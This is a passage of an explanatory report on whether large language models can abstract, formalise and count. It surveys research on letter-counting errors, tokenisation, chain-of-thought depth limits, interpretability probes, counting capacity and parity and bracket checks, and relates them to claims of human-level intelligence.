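# Abstraction, formalisation and counting in large language models, and the claim of human-level intelligence

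## What is claimed, and how language models read and answer

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text and then, in most cases, trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. In 2026, frontier models, the most capable LLMs at the time, proved major mathematical theorems. In May of that year, Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary above its search results, gave two as the number of p's in the word "Google". PC Gamer's *There are two 'P's in the word Google* reports that its writer typed in the question and got the same answer. In *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count*, Yank-Jacobs (2026) asked how the same technology could prove theorems and miscount letters.

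The puzzle bears on a much bigger claim, that LLMs already have human-level general intelligence, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Chen, Belkin and colleagues made that claim in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026). Their informal starting definition, which appears in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, is any system that can do nearly all the mental tasks that people can. Sceptics doubt that a system can meet that definition, however good its mathematics, if it miscounts the letters in a common word or misses a rule that people spot at once.

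Part of the disagreement is over what human-level intelligence should require. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to match the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides that range into ten components worth 10% each, following the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results. GPT-5, OpenAI's model of 2025, scored 57%. As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out, the systems of 2025 fail this definition because it requires them to match the adult across all the components, and their abilities were uneven, strong on knowledge but with almost nothing for storing new long-term memories. The score is now out of date, but the list of components is still useful for placing abstraction, formalisation and counting among human abilities.

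### Abstraction, formalisation and counting

Abstraction means finding the rule that several examples share and applying it to a case that looks different. Someone who learns that "pots" becomes "stop" and "live" becomes "evil" can work out that the rule reverses the order, and can then turn 1-2-3 into 3-2-1, though no example contained a number. Hendrycks and colleagues call the rule-finding part induction, give it 4 of their 100 points, and place it under reasoning about new problems, which habit and learned routines cannot solve alone. A system without it could only reuse solutions it already had, which is why so much of the argument over general intelligence is about it.

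Formalisation means turning a statement or argument in ordinary language into a precise symbolic form that follows fixed rules. In one of Hendrycks and colleagues' sample questions, Janet has 22 green pens and 10 yellow ones, then buys 6 bags of 9 blue pens and 2 bags of 6 red ones. The formal version of her total is 22 + 10 + 6 × 9 + 2 × 6, which a pocket calculator can evaluate to 98. Someone who can write that expression can apply the same arithmetic to debts or planets, so the skill is more general than knowledge about pens. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, borrow a distinction from cognitive science between two stages of reasoning, first deciding how to represent a problem and then deriving conclusions from that representation. A wrong final answer is not enough to tell which stage failed.

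Counting means giving the exact number of items of a stated kind, whatever the items and however many there are. It is not one of the ten components, but it draws on working memory because the counter has to hold and update a running total. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) propose counting identical items as the simplest test of work in which every earlier step matters, since each item adds one to the total and no item records the total. They note that a person with a pencil can count without limit. By their own account, it is a hypothesis that the test predicts anything about longer work.

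### From text to tokens to an answer

An LLM receives text as tokens, which are often parts of words, rather than as a row of letters. A separate program, the tokeniser, splits the text into these tokens. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) gives the example of "strawberry" split into "str", "aw" and "berry", though another tokeniser may split it differently. Each token then becomes a list of numbers. The list need not explicitly encode that "berry" contains two r's, although a model can learn such facts in training.

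The lists of numbers then pass through a fixed stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current LLMs, each layer recalculates the numbers at every position in the text from the previous layer's output at that position and the earlier ones. The top layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the stack again to get the next one.

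In one pass through L layers, information can therefore travel at most L steps, a consequence that *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) works out in detail. A longer question makes the computation wider but not deeper, because the extra positions are processed in parallel. Depth grows only when the model writes a token and that token comes back as input, so an answer of T tokens allows T passes, each building on the last. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) also describes this limit, in which a single pass does a vast amount of work in parallel but very little in series.

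He and colleagues turn the limit into a bound on accuracy. They treat one pass as a shallow circuit, a network of simple logic gates whose depth stays constant however long the input gets. The *ceiling* of a task is the best accuracy that any such circuit can reach on it:

$$\text{ceiling}_n = \sup_{C}\ \Pr_{x}\big[\,C(x) = y(x)\,\big]$$

Here x is a random question of length n, y(x) is its correct answer, and C ranges over circuits of a fixed depth whose size grows no faster than a fixed power of n. On some tasks the ceiling is no better than guessing. In the main example, the task is to take a long series of rearrangements of five objects, each from a set of 60, and name the single rearrangement that they combine to produce. A guess is right one time in 60. He and colleagues trained small transformers to write down the running result after each rearrangement, and these solved the task at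 every length tested, from 8 to 128. When the researchers erased the written results, accuracy fell to the guessing rate. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, had already proved that a transformer of fixed depth that writes T steps can solve any problem that a circuit of size T can solve.

These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculated that a related bound would start to constrain ordinary models only at prompt lengths beyond 10 to the power of 10<sup>34</sup> tokens. The theorems don't explain miscounting either. The circuits may contain majority gates, which let a single layer count, so the depth argument doesn't rule out a correct count in one pass. Dai and Fan likewise note that no theoretical result predicts or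 forbids counting at any length, which is why they measured it.

### Written steps, tools and notes

A direct answer is one that the model gives without writing out any working first. In a reasoning mode, the model writes intermediate steps, often hidden from the user, before it answers. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought. They can make a very large difference to accuracy. Kurtulush gave 800 school-level word problems to Qwen-2.5-32B, a fairly small and by 2026 rather old model from Alibaba, and capped the reply at 32 tokens, which left no room for working. The model got 39.9% right, compared with 93.8% when it had room to write out its steps. On multiple-choice science questions, the steps made almost no difference (94.5% against 95.2%), and a smaller Qwen model got worse at writing short programs when told to reason first, falling from 74.4% to 45.7%.

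He and colleagues ran the reverse experiment. They let open reasoning models work through competition mathematics, then erased the working before the final answer. Accuracy dropped by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of the working did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling its individual tokens reduced it as much as erasing the working did, so the models were evidently using what the steps contained.

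Jiang and Zhai found a similar gain, and its limits, in GPT-5.4, a much newer model. They described a queue through shuffled statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked whether the person at one end was in front of the person at the other. Over queues of 4 to 1,024 people, the model answered 77.1% of these yes-or-no questions correctly with reasoning switched off and 99.9% at high reasoning effort. A further test used 2,048 people and also changed how the statements were presented. High effort still gave 94.0% on the original wording, but only 65.0% when some statements read "Bob is behind Amy" instead. More written steps let the model handle much longer queues before it began to fail. Counting identical items seems to be an exception, since Dai and Fan found no median gain from reasoning across 77 models they tested with and without it.

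Tool use goes further, because a model that can run code can write a two-line program to count the r's in "strawberry". The program works on letters, so the tokeniser no longer matters. The harness is the software that makes this possible. It assembles the prompt, passes requests to tools, feeds back the results and controls what information is kept for later use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for an agent, meaning a system that acts and adjusts to what happens, as LLM plus harness. Without a harness, a model can keep information only in the text it is processing and in the numerical weights fixed during training. A harness can add files that the model writes and later reads.

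Whether success with a notebook or a program counts as the *model's* success depends partly on what one wants to judge. Van Duijn and colleagues cite the philosophical view that a notebook someone reliably consults is part of that person's thinking. Anyone who accepts this for people has little reason to reject it for machines. But a score is then almost meaningless unless one knows what the harness allowed. Such conditions also matter when judging the count of p's in "Google", because a search summary has to appear almost at once, presumably with far less computation than a new theorem.

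### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, restate the distinction without referring to knowledge, so that it fits machines. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, while an anxious student who knows the material may fail. A student who cannot do a sum mentally may do it immediately with pen and paper.

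Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers usually apply the distinction to LLMs in one direction only, discounting successes and taking failures at face value. In one of their examples, a model may choose wrongly when asked whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is the better sentence. The results are often better when researchers instead compare the probabilities that models assign to the two sentences. The explicit question also requires the model to judge sentences on request, which has nothing to do with tracking agreement between subject and verb.

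The distinction can excuse too much, though, because no test could count against a model if the prompt, the tokens or the time limit could always be blamed. Jiang and Zhai propose a criterion that a test can contradict. To be competent, a model has to be right on every version of a problem that the same rule governs, including longer and reworded versions. GPT-4.1, answering directly, got 77.5% of the 1,024-person queues right in the original wording, but it got both wordings right in only 56.8% of pairs. On this criterion, a pass supports a claim only over the range tested, and a failure does not locate the fault inside the model. Those limits seem about right. One wrong answer is weak evidence that an ability is missing, but the evidence is much stronger if the model still fails when the question is reworded and it has a workable answer format and room for written steps.

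Looking inside the network would help more. Van Duijn and colleagues give the highest rank to experiments that alter a model's internal state and check whether the answer changes accordingly. These experiments need access to the model's weights, so they are scarce and mostly cover small models.

### Familiar questions and fair comparisons

Correct answers can also mislead. The usual suspected cause is contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in a model's training data. A model may then reproduce an answer without having the ability the question was meant to test, and it is often impossible to tell from the score whether this has happened. The multiple-choice science questions in Kurtulush's study come from a set on which no system of 2018 did significantly better than random choice, about 25%. The three models in the study scored between 82% and 95% with direct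 answers. They are certainly more capable than their predecessors, but their training data may also have included the questions, and Kurtulush does not claim to know how much each factor explains. Jiang and Zhai avoid depending on published questions by generating new ones, though a model may still be familiar with the general type.

Familiarity can help even when the exact question is new. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment, published in 2024, in which GPT-4 had to decode messages in a simple cipher. The model succeeded 51% of the time when the message was a likely sentence and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one, though the cipher was equally simple in both cases. People show a milder form of this when they overlook a typo in a predictable sentence.

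A claim of "human-level" performance also needs a human score measured under similar conditions. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the task. When Andrew Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. The same care is needed when the model has the advantage, such as when it can run code and the person has no pencil.

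### The cases and the abilities they test

Eight cases test these abilities. Two are about counting: one uses the letters in a word, and the other combines rows of repeated symbols with brackets that have to match, which adds a formal rule to the count. A third combines changed versions of school word problems, which test formalisation, with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, which tests whether a model can follow a formal rule through many moves. Four test abstraction, using letter-string analogies in unfamiliar alphabets, grid puzzles with only a few examples, games without instructions, and number sequences with a hidden rule. The remaining case, turning mathematics into proofs that a computer can check, tests formalisation in its most demanding form.

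## Counting the letters in a word

In 2024, users noticed that leading chatbots often miscounted the r's in "strawberry", which has three. A year later, most leading models got that word right, but some still failed on similar questions. In August 2025, days after OpenAI released GPT-5, people asked ChatGPT how many b's are in "blueberry", and it answered three instead of two. One user, Kieran Healy, disputed the answer repeatedly and wrote the word in several ways, but ChatGPT kept answering three. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the router, the part of ChatGPT that sends a question either to a reasoning model or to a quicker one, had been broken at the time. But the quicker model made the same mistake when people queried it without the router, so the broken router can't have been the whole cause.

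In May 2026, Google's search summaries also miscounted letters. A PC Gamer writer asked how many p's are in "Google" and how many r's are in "enigmatic". For "enigmatic", the summary answered one, then spelled the word correctly, with no r. Google told the news site TechCrunch that counting within words was "a known challenge for LLMs" and that it was working on a fix. The wrong answer about "Google" later stopped appearing in the writer's Chrome browser but still appeared in Firefox, so Google may have been switching off the summary for such questions rather than correcting the count.

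The "enigmatic" reply shows that a model can produce the right letters and still give the wrong number. The spelling came too late to affect the count. To answer directly about "strawberry", split into "str", "aw" and "berry", a model must have learned how many r's each token contains, and it must then add them up:

$$1 + 0 + 2 = 3$$

A wrong total could mean that the letters are unavailable to the model, or that they are available but the model fails to use them.

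### How often models miscount

Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*, asked GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, to count the r's in 7,790 English words. It got 1,188 wrong, about 15%. They then fine-tuned it (trained it a little further) on examples of this one task, using a separate set of words, and the errors fell to 57.

The extra training also cut GPT-4o's error rate for counting m's from 11.8% to 1.6%. Learning only how many r's each token contains would not have helped it count m's, so this result suggests that the model already had much of the spelling it needed and learned to use it better. The error rate for a's hardly changed (13.0% before, 12.6% after), and Conde and colleagues don't explain why.

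Companies may also have trained their models on the famous question itself. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports evidence of this from January 2026. In November 2025, the same researchers had found that the leading models answered the "strawberry" question correctly, but that ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 could still get small variations wrong. Gemini gave a wrong answer when the question included an extra r in "strawberry" and a distracting parenthesis. These were a few hand-picked examples, so they show that errors were easy to find at the time, but not how common they were.

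For newer models there are proper measurements on a closely related task. Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, tested eight open-weight models (models that anyone can download), most of them from 2026. They asked for the total number of letters in a string rather than the number of r's, which still requires knowing how long each token is. With four worked examples in the prompt and reasoning switched off, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 got 69.8% right in its 2-billion-parameter version, 88.0% at 9 billion and 95.8% at 27 billion. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets.)

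Larni and colleagues also compared direct answers with reasoning mode, this time without worked examples. Direct answers were right 97.7% of the time on English words that formed a single token, but 46.2% of the time on words of six or more tokens. In reasoning mode the figures were 100% and 75%. Reasoning did not always help with other questions about letters. It lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy at recognising palindromes from 95.2% to 88.6%. All eight models are much smaller than the frontier models of late 2026, which probably do better.

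Tool use removes the difficulty. In *LLM The Genius Paradox*, Xu and Ma (2024) asked models specialised in programming to write Python code for letter counting and three similar tasks. The code solved the tasks perfectly when run. But when the same models answered in ordinary language, they did no better than general-purpose ones.

### Do tokens hide the letters?

The usual explanation for these errors is that the model doesn't receive words as individual letters. PC Gamer quotes Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, as saying that a model has one encoding for the word "the" and no information about the letters T, H and E.

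Xu and Ma tested this explanation on GPT-4o and eight smaller open models. If tokens were the main obstacle, showing the models separate letters should have helped. They put dashes, spaces or commas between the letters, and in another version they made the tokeniser split the word into single letters. Neither approach noticeably improved the results, and some models got worse.

They also rejected two other explanations:

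- **Too little training on letters.** Xu and Ma gave the models film reviews and tweets written out character by character and asked what feeling they expressed. Accuracy dropped only a little. This is rather weak evidence about counting, since a model could do it by putting the letters back together into familiar words.
- **Too many different letters in a word.** An earlier theoretical study had predicted that counting would get harder as the number of distinct letters grew. Xu and Ma varied that number while holding word length fixed, and found no clear effect. Accuracy did fall as words grew beyond ten letters.

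On Xu and Ma's letter-counting test, GPT-4o got 82.4% right and the eight smaller models got between 27.2% and 60.8%. But the letter always occurred at least once, and on average only 1.22 times, so the correct answer must have been "one" for at least about 78% of the words. Always answering "one" would have beaten all the smaller models. All five rewordings of the question raised GPT-4o's score, the best of them to 93.4%, so its results don't really support Xu and Ma's conclusion that phrasing makes no difference.

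The result for written reasoning is much clearer. Every reasoning method Xu and Ma tried improved letter counting, and GPT-4o came close to 100%. In one example, Llama 3, a small model from Meta, answered directly that "confusable" contains two a's. When it reasoned first, it wrote out c-o-n-f-u-s-a-b-l-e, looked for the a's and found one. The model produced that spelling itself, even though its tokens supposedly hide the letters. Separating the letters in the question had not helped with direct answers, so the steps after the spelling must have mattered too.

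Uzan and Pinter (2026), in *CHARBENCH*, object to experiments that split words up. Letters separated by dashes form a longer string than the original word and are unlike most training data, so a model may fail on them for reasons unrelated to tokens. Uzan and Pinter left the words intact and checked whether the way the tokeniser split a word predicted errors. Their test draws on 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters, with each length equally common. They gave it to seven models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two large versions of Llama, and told them to reply with only a number.

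On average, the models counted a given letter correctly 77.3% of the time, with GPT-4o the best at 89.5%. They did far worse at locating letters, averaging 32.4% when asked for the position of a letter's last occurrence.

Uzan and Pinter then calculated how strongly each property of a word went with a correct answer. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and a negative one means that accuracy falls as the property increases. These are the figures for GPT-4o:

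| Property of the word | Counting a letter | Finding its first position | Finding its last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of letters in the word | −0.10 | −0.14 | −0.18 |
| Size of the correct answer | −0.34 | −0.17 | −0.13 |
| Number of tokens | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Average letters per token | −0.08 | −0.16 | −0.19 |
| Length of the token that holds the letter | – | −0.25 | −0.26 |

Counting errors correlated mainly with how many times the letter occurred. GPT-4o was more likely to miscount a letter that occurred three times than one that occurred once, and the number of tokens in the word made practically no difference. The average over all seven models shows the same pattern. When the task was to find a letter's position, the length of the token containing the letter mattered most. This makes sense if a token's internal representation encodes which letters it contains better than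 their order.

These correlations can't show how well the same models would count if they had been trained on individual letters from the start. Every word in the test reached the models as tokens, so the correlations only compare one way of splitting words into tokens with another.

Larni and colleagues found a larger effect of tokens by comparing English words with random strings of the same lengths. Tokenisers are built around common sequences, so they cut random strings into smaller pieces, averaging 1.9 letters per token compared with 3.2 for English. Across their tasks, 25 of 197 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of those. If models were relying on familiarity, the English words should have been easier. Long tokens therefore seem to make the tasks harder, although most comparisons showed no detectable difference. Their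 figures for English words of one token and of six or more are weaker evidence, because words with more tokens also tend to be longer.

Tokens can make spelling harder for a model to use, though the model may still be able to learn it. Errors also increase with the number of letters the model has to count, which the tokeniser alone would not explain.

### How a model learns to spell

A model that receives only tokens has to learn their spelling indirectly. People seldom write that "berry" contains two r's, because any reader can see it. Typos, rhymes, abbreviations and words spelled out letter by letter presumably give some clues.

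In *The Strawberry Problem*, Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025) studied this process by training small transformers from scratch on artificial tasks. Seven tasks involved rearranging or removing whole words, and twelve required knowledge of letters, such as deleting every r from a sentence or writing each word backwards. None of the 19 tasks involved counting. Each word was a random string that formed one token, so the models could learn its spelling only from the tasks.

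Accuracy on the letter tasks stayed near zero for a long time and then rose suddenly. The rise came later when the vocabulary was larger or the tokens were longer. With 8,192 tokens of four letters each, it still hadn't come after 750,000 training steps in a model with 10 million parameters. It came after 180,000 steps in a model with 45 million parameters, and after 81,000 in one with 150 million.

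Cosma and colleagues explain the jump with percolation theory, which describes how a network becomes connected as links are added. Here the links run between tokens and the letters they contain. Early in training the model has learned only scattered links, which are of little use for a new word. Past a certain number, the separate clusters join up and the model can suddenly handle most of the vocabulary. On this account the training step *t* at which the jump occurs should grow as

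$$t \propto \sqrt{|V|\,k}$$

where |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and k is the number of letters in each. Doubling the vocabulary should delay the jump by a factor of about 1.41. In the 45-million-parameter model, going from 8,192 to 16,384 tokens moved it from 180,000 steps to 260,000, a factor of 1.44.

Another version of the model could look up the letters of each token through an extra module. This added one million parameters to the 10-million-parameter model, and the jump then came at 77,000 steps. So the tokens were the bottleneck in this experiment, though a small addition removed it. On sentences from Wikipedia, the ordinary model didn't learn the letter tasks at all in the time available.

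The models here are thousands of times smaller than commercial LLMs, which train for much longer and on far more varied text, so the results don't show when, or how completely, a frontier model learns to spell. They do help explain why a model's spelling can still be patchy after it has mastered material that people find much harder. How hard something is for people has little to do with how often the training text contains the relevant information.

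### Letter counts inside the network

Researchers can also look for information about a word's letters in the numbers that pass between a model's layers. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, April 2026) did this with open models of 2 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each model first completed sentences such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" in a single pass, without writing out any steps. The correct answers were one, two and three in equal numbers, so always answering "one" would score 33%, and the models scored about the same. Qwen and Gemma mostly answered "one", while Llama spread its answers almost evenly over the three numbers.

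The researchers then trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that tries to read the correct count from a model's internal state:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{c}\,(W\mathbf{h})_c$$

Here **h** is the list of numbers at one position in one layer, and W is a table of weights with a row for each possible count c. The probe multiplies the two and picks the count with the highest score. If it succeeds on words outside its training data, the internal state must contain some information correlated with the count.

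At the last token of the word, the probes were right more than 80% of the time in most layers, including when the model went on to answer incorrectly. At the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer, the probes' accuracy was below 80% for the Qwen model examined most closely, so the model had apparently lost some of the information by then.

To see where the wrong answer came from, Datta and colleagues translated the state at each layer into probabilities for the next token, as if the network had ended there. They then tracked the gap

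$$\Delta_p = P(\text{answer given}) - P(\text{correct answer})$$

The gap widened in the last layer, by about 30 percentage points in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen and 7 points in the Llama of the same size. The researchers conclude that a few components in the late layers suppress a correct count that earlier layers had encoded. Models of 7 to 9 billion parameters showed the same pattern, as did versions trained to follow instructions.

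The word "suppress" may be too strong. The researchers measured this gap only on questions the model got wrong, so the wrong answer had to be ahead by the end. Its late lead is informative, but a model that never settled on the correct count and fell back on a default guess in its final layer might show much the same pattern. When the researchers ran a further test, copying internal states from one prompt into another, they found only faint traces of suppression.

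A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, showed this with their first counting test. They chose words so that each count was well represented, but a word that contains the same letter three times is usually long. Word length alone therefore predicted the correct count 43.9% of the time, compared with 31.1% for always choosing the most common count. In 14 of the 16 models they studied, the probe did no better than simple rules of this kind, based only on the word.

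Balancing the lengths wasn't enough. About half of the questions with the answer three were about the letter e, so the letter alone predicted the answer 46% of the time. The number of repeated letters in the word predicted it 59% of the time. Acharya and colleagues rebuilt the test until none of these shortcuts helped much. On the new version, probes beat the best remaining shortcut in 14 of 16 models when the prompt contained three worked examples, and in all 16 when it contained none, so the models' internal states do contain some information about the count. Datta and colleagues had also balanced their words by count, so word length probably explains some of their 80%, although the figure seems too high for length to explain all of it.

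Acharya and colleagues also separated what a model stores about a word from what it works out when asked. They took 16 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and read the internal state at the word in a sentence that contains no question, such as "The word 'cat' appears in this sentence". In every model, the state encoded the word's first, last and most frequent letters. For the last letter, about 70% of this information was already in the token's initial list of numbers, before any layer had processed it. Guzdial's description is therefore too strong, because training puts a good deal of information about a token's spelling into those initial numbers.

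When the prompt did ask about a letter, more information appeared at the position where the model answers, mostly in the second half of the network. For questions such as which letter comes last, this late signal was stronger in larger models. In the smallest Qwen3, the answer position held less information about the last letter than the word itself did, while in Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 it held more. The signal did not grow as reliably with model size for counting questions. On the rebuilt counting tests, the probes were 10 to 15 percentage points more accurate than the models' answers at every size.

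That gap isn't an exact measure of unused ability, because a probe learns from hundreds of labelled examples and the model saw three. A successful probe also doesn't prove that the model uses the information the probe finds. Still, the models' behaviour is consistent with the probe results. Models that miscount the letters in a word when they answer immediately can often spell it, and they usually count correctly after spelling it. For common words, the model mostly has the letters available but uses them unreliably when it answers directly.

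Miscounting the p's in "Google" is therefore poor evidence that a system cannot spell or count, but better evidence that it does not check its answers. A person who isn't sure how many r's are in a word will spell it out before answering, whereas the search summary gave its number first and did not correct it when the letters that followed contradicted it.

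## Counting repeated symbols and checking brackets

A model receives the letters of a word grouped into tokens. In a row such as "a, a, a, a", commas separate the items, so the model doesn't have to spell anything and only has to count. Checking whether brackets match requires applying a formal rule as well as counting. If models miscounted only because of spelling, they should do well on both tasks.

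### How far models can count

Dai and Fan, in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, the first version of their study (May 2026), gave 126 model variants rows of identical items and told them to reply with one integer. The test starts at a length L of 32. It draws 16 lengths at random from 20% below L to 20% above it, so from about 26 to 38, and averages the errors:

$$\text{error}(L) = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16}\frac{|\hat{x}_k - x_k|}{L}$$

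Here $x_k$ is the true number of items in row $k$ and $\hat{x}_k$ is the model's answer. If the error is under 5%, the test moves on to longer rows. Once a model fails, the test uses lengths between the last pass and the failure to find the boundary. The greatest length the model passes is its *stable counting capacity*.

A model that recognised only the rough length of the rows, and gave the same number for all 16, would be off by about 10% on average. In *The Limits of Exact State Tracking in Language Models*, the supplement to the study, Dai and Fan estimate that such a model would have about a 0.025% chance of passing. But a model that was always off by 4% would pass every time, so a capacity of 2,000 does not mean a model can count 2,000 items exactly.

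The revised version of the study is stricter. Dai and Fan tested 205 models on one length after another, starting from a single item, and accepted only exact answers. A model's capacity is now the length beyond which it is wrong more often than right. For some models the two measures give very different numbers:

| Model | May test (error under 5%) | Revised test (exact), reasoning off | Revised test (exact), reasoning on |
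|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2,176 | 580 | 627 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 768 | 618 | 622 |
| GPT-5.4 | 608 | 208 | 174 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 304 | 445 | 404 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 113 | 152 |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 179 | 132 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 94 | 96 |
| Kimi K3 | – | 54 | 51 |

Gemini 3 Flash did better on the stricter test, perhaps because one very wrong answer among 16 can push the average error in the May test above 5%. The highest exact capacity was 627, and the median was 50. Claude Opus 4, which scored the 627, accepts texts of 200,000 tokens.

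Newer models do not reliably count higher than older ones. With reasoning off, the exact capacity fell from 618 in Claude Opus 4.6 to 158 in Claude Opus 4.7. The median was 35 for models released in 2023, based on only four models, and 27, 44 and 56 for those released in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Two runs of the same model can differ by 20 to 30%, so small differences mean little, but a fall of three quarters is well outside that range. The catalogue appears to end in August 2026 and has no results for GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2, so these limits may be out of date for the strongest models.

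Models lose count abruptly. In ten models that Dai and Fan tested repeatedly, accuracy typically dropped from above 80% to below 20% over a range about one tenth of the model's capacity. In the May data, wrong answers clustered at round numbers, most often 500, even when the true count was far away. But of the 47 wrong answers Gemini 3.7 Flash gave past its limit, 32 were exactly 100 too low. It made the same error when it had to answer in words, writing "one hundred ninety-seven" for 297, so writing digits was not the cause. It seems to have kept track of the units while losing a hundred, since it got 233 of 240 answers right when asked only for the last digit of the count, on rows of up to 479 items.

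Changing the symbols can greatly affect how far a model can count. Claude Sonnet 5 counted a's up to 89 when commas separated them, but only up to 19 when section signs (§) did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 370 to 42, while Gemini 3.7 Flash hardly changed (351 and 349). According to Dai and Fan, Hasani and colleagues (2025) found an internal counter that updates with each item and uses the separators as a shortcut, which may explain why a new separator can lower the count so much. Across 16 models and 11 combinations of symbol and separator, 77% of the variation in counting capacity came from the choice of model and only 6% from the symbols. The rest came from noise and from particular models reacting to particular symbols. So models that count well with some symbols mostly count well with others, but some of these models lack anything like a general method that works on any item.

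### The count inside the network

Dai and Fan examined what happens when Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, reaches its counting limit. It made its first error at 27 items, then kept answering 60, and later 100. They fitted a linear readout, similar to the probes used on letter counts, to the model's internal state at four layers. The readout followed the true count closely while the answers were right, and stopped doing so at the point where they went wrong.

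Dai and Fan then replaced parts of the model's internal state for a row of 10 a's with those from rows of 1 to 26 a's. Replacing the states at the a's themselves changed the answer most around layer 31 of 62. Replacing the state at the last position before the reply changed it only around layer 51. The model apparently tracks its progress along the row and transfers that record to the last position late in the network. Dai and Fan compare this to counting on fingers, with a limited supply of internal states that eventually runs out. When they reset the count readable from the internal state to the correct value in rows that were too long, the model still did not reliably answer correctly.

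Dai and Fan's later experiments suggest that the finger comparison is too simple. In six open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, they found that a readout from an early layer still rose with the true count after the model had begun to fail, though in five of the six it rose only a third to half as fast as before. The readout from the last layer fell as the count rose. The models kept some information about size, but it was no longer exact and did not reach the answer.

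Much smaller models can represent the correct count internally but still give a wrong answer. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five Llama and Qwen models how many times "apple" appeared in a list of ten words. The 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 always answered 8, and the 3-billion-parameter version always answered 14. Probes could read the correct number at almost every layer. In each of the three models that failed, a block about nine tenths of the way through the network overwrote it with a wrong number, and disabling that block changed the wrong answer. Separating the words with commas made the larger Llama answer correctly.

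When every item is the same, however, the count equals the length of the list, so a probe may be detecting the model's position in the text, which any transformer has to represent. Dai and Fan mixed other symbols into the row so that count and length varied separately. Probes could still recover both, each from a different part of the internal state. But the models' direct answers were right only 10 to 48% of the time, even at counts they handled easily in rows of a single symbol.

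### Parity, products and brackets

A capacity measured by majority can hide mistakes on very small problems. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, looks for exactly those mistakes. The *zero-error horizon* is the largest size up to which a model makes no error at all. For a given model, task and prompt, let $T_n$ be the set of all problems of size n or smaller, and C the set that the model answers correctly when it always picks its most probable next token. Then

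$$\text{ZEH} = \max\{\,n : T_n \subseteq C\,\}$$

In January 2026 Sato reported the horizons of GPT-5.2 on several tasks, all with direct answers. One was parity, where the correct answer is 1 if a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 if it contains an even number. GPT-5.2 had a horizon of 4. It got all 30 strings of one to four digits right, but it answered 1 for 11000, which has two 1s and therefore even parity.

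Sato's title overstates this result, since GPT-5.2 counted rows of up to 113 a's in Dai and Fan's test of direct answers. The digits in 11000 have no separators, so the tokeniser may have put several of them into one token, which would cause some of the same difficulty as with letters.

For multiplication, the size of a problem is the larger of the two numbers, and GPT-5.2 had a horizon of 126. That means it gave all 15,876 products up to 126 × 126 correctly. It failed on 127 × 82:

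$$127 \times 82 = 127 \times 80 + 127 \times 2 = 10{,}160 + 254 = 10{,}414$$

GPT-5.2 answered 10,314, exactly 100 too low. Errors like this, with most digits right, look like slips in long multiplication. Sato found that the share of wrong products off by a multiple of ten, up to 100, rose from 58% in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 90% in the largest. The correlation between how often a product appeared in a large collection of web text and whether the model got it right fell from 0.27 to 0.04. Larger models seem to rely less on remembered products and more on a procedure, which they carry out imperfectly.

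To check brackets, one tracks the depth, which starts at zero, rises by one for each opening bracket and falls by one for each closing bracket. The string is balanced if the depth never drops below zero and ends at zero. A balanced string has as many opening brackets as closing ones, so its length is even. GPT-5.2 nevertheless judged an 11-character string of opening brackets followed by closing brackets to be balanced.

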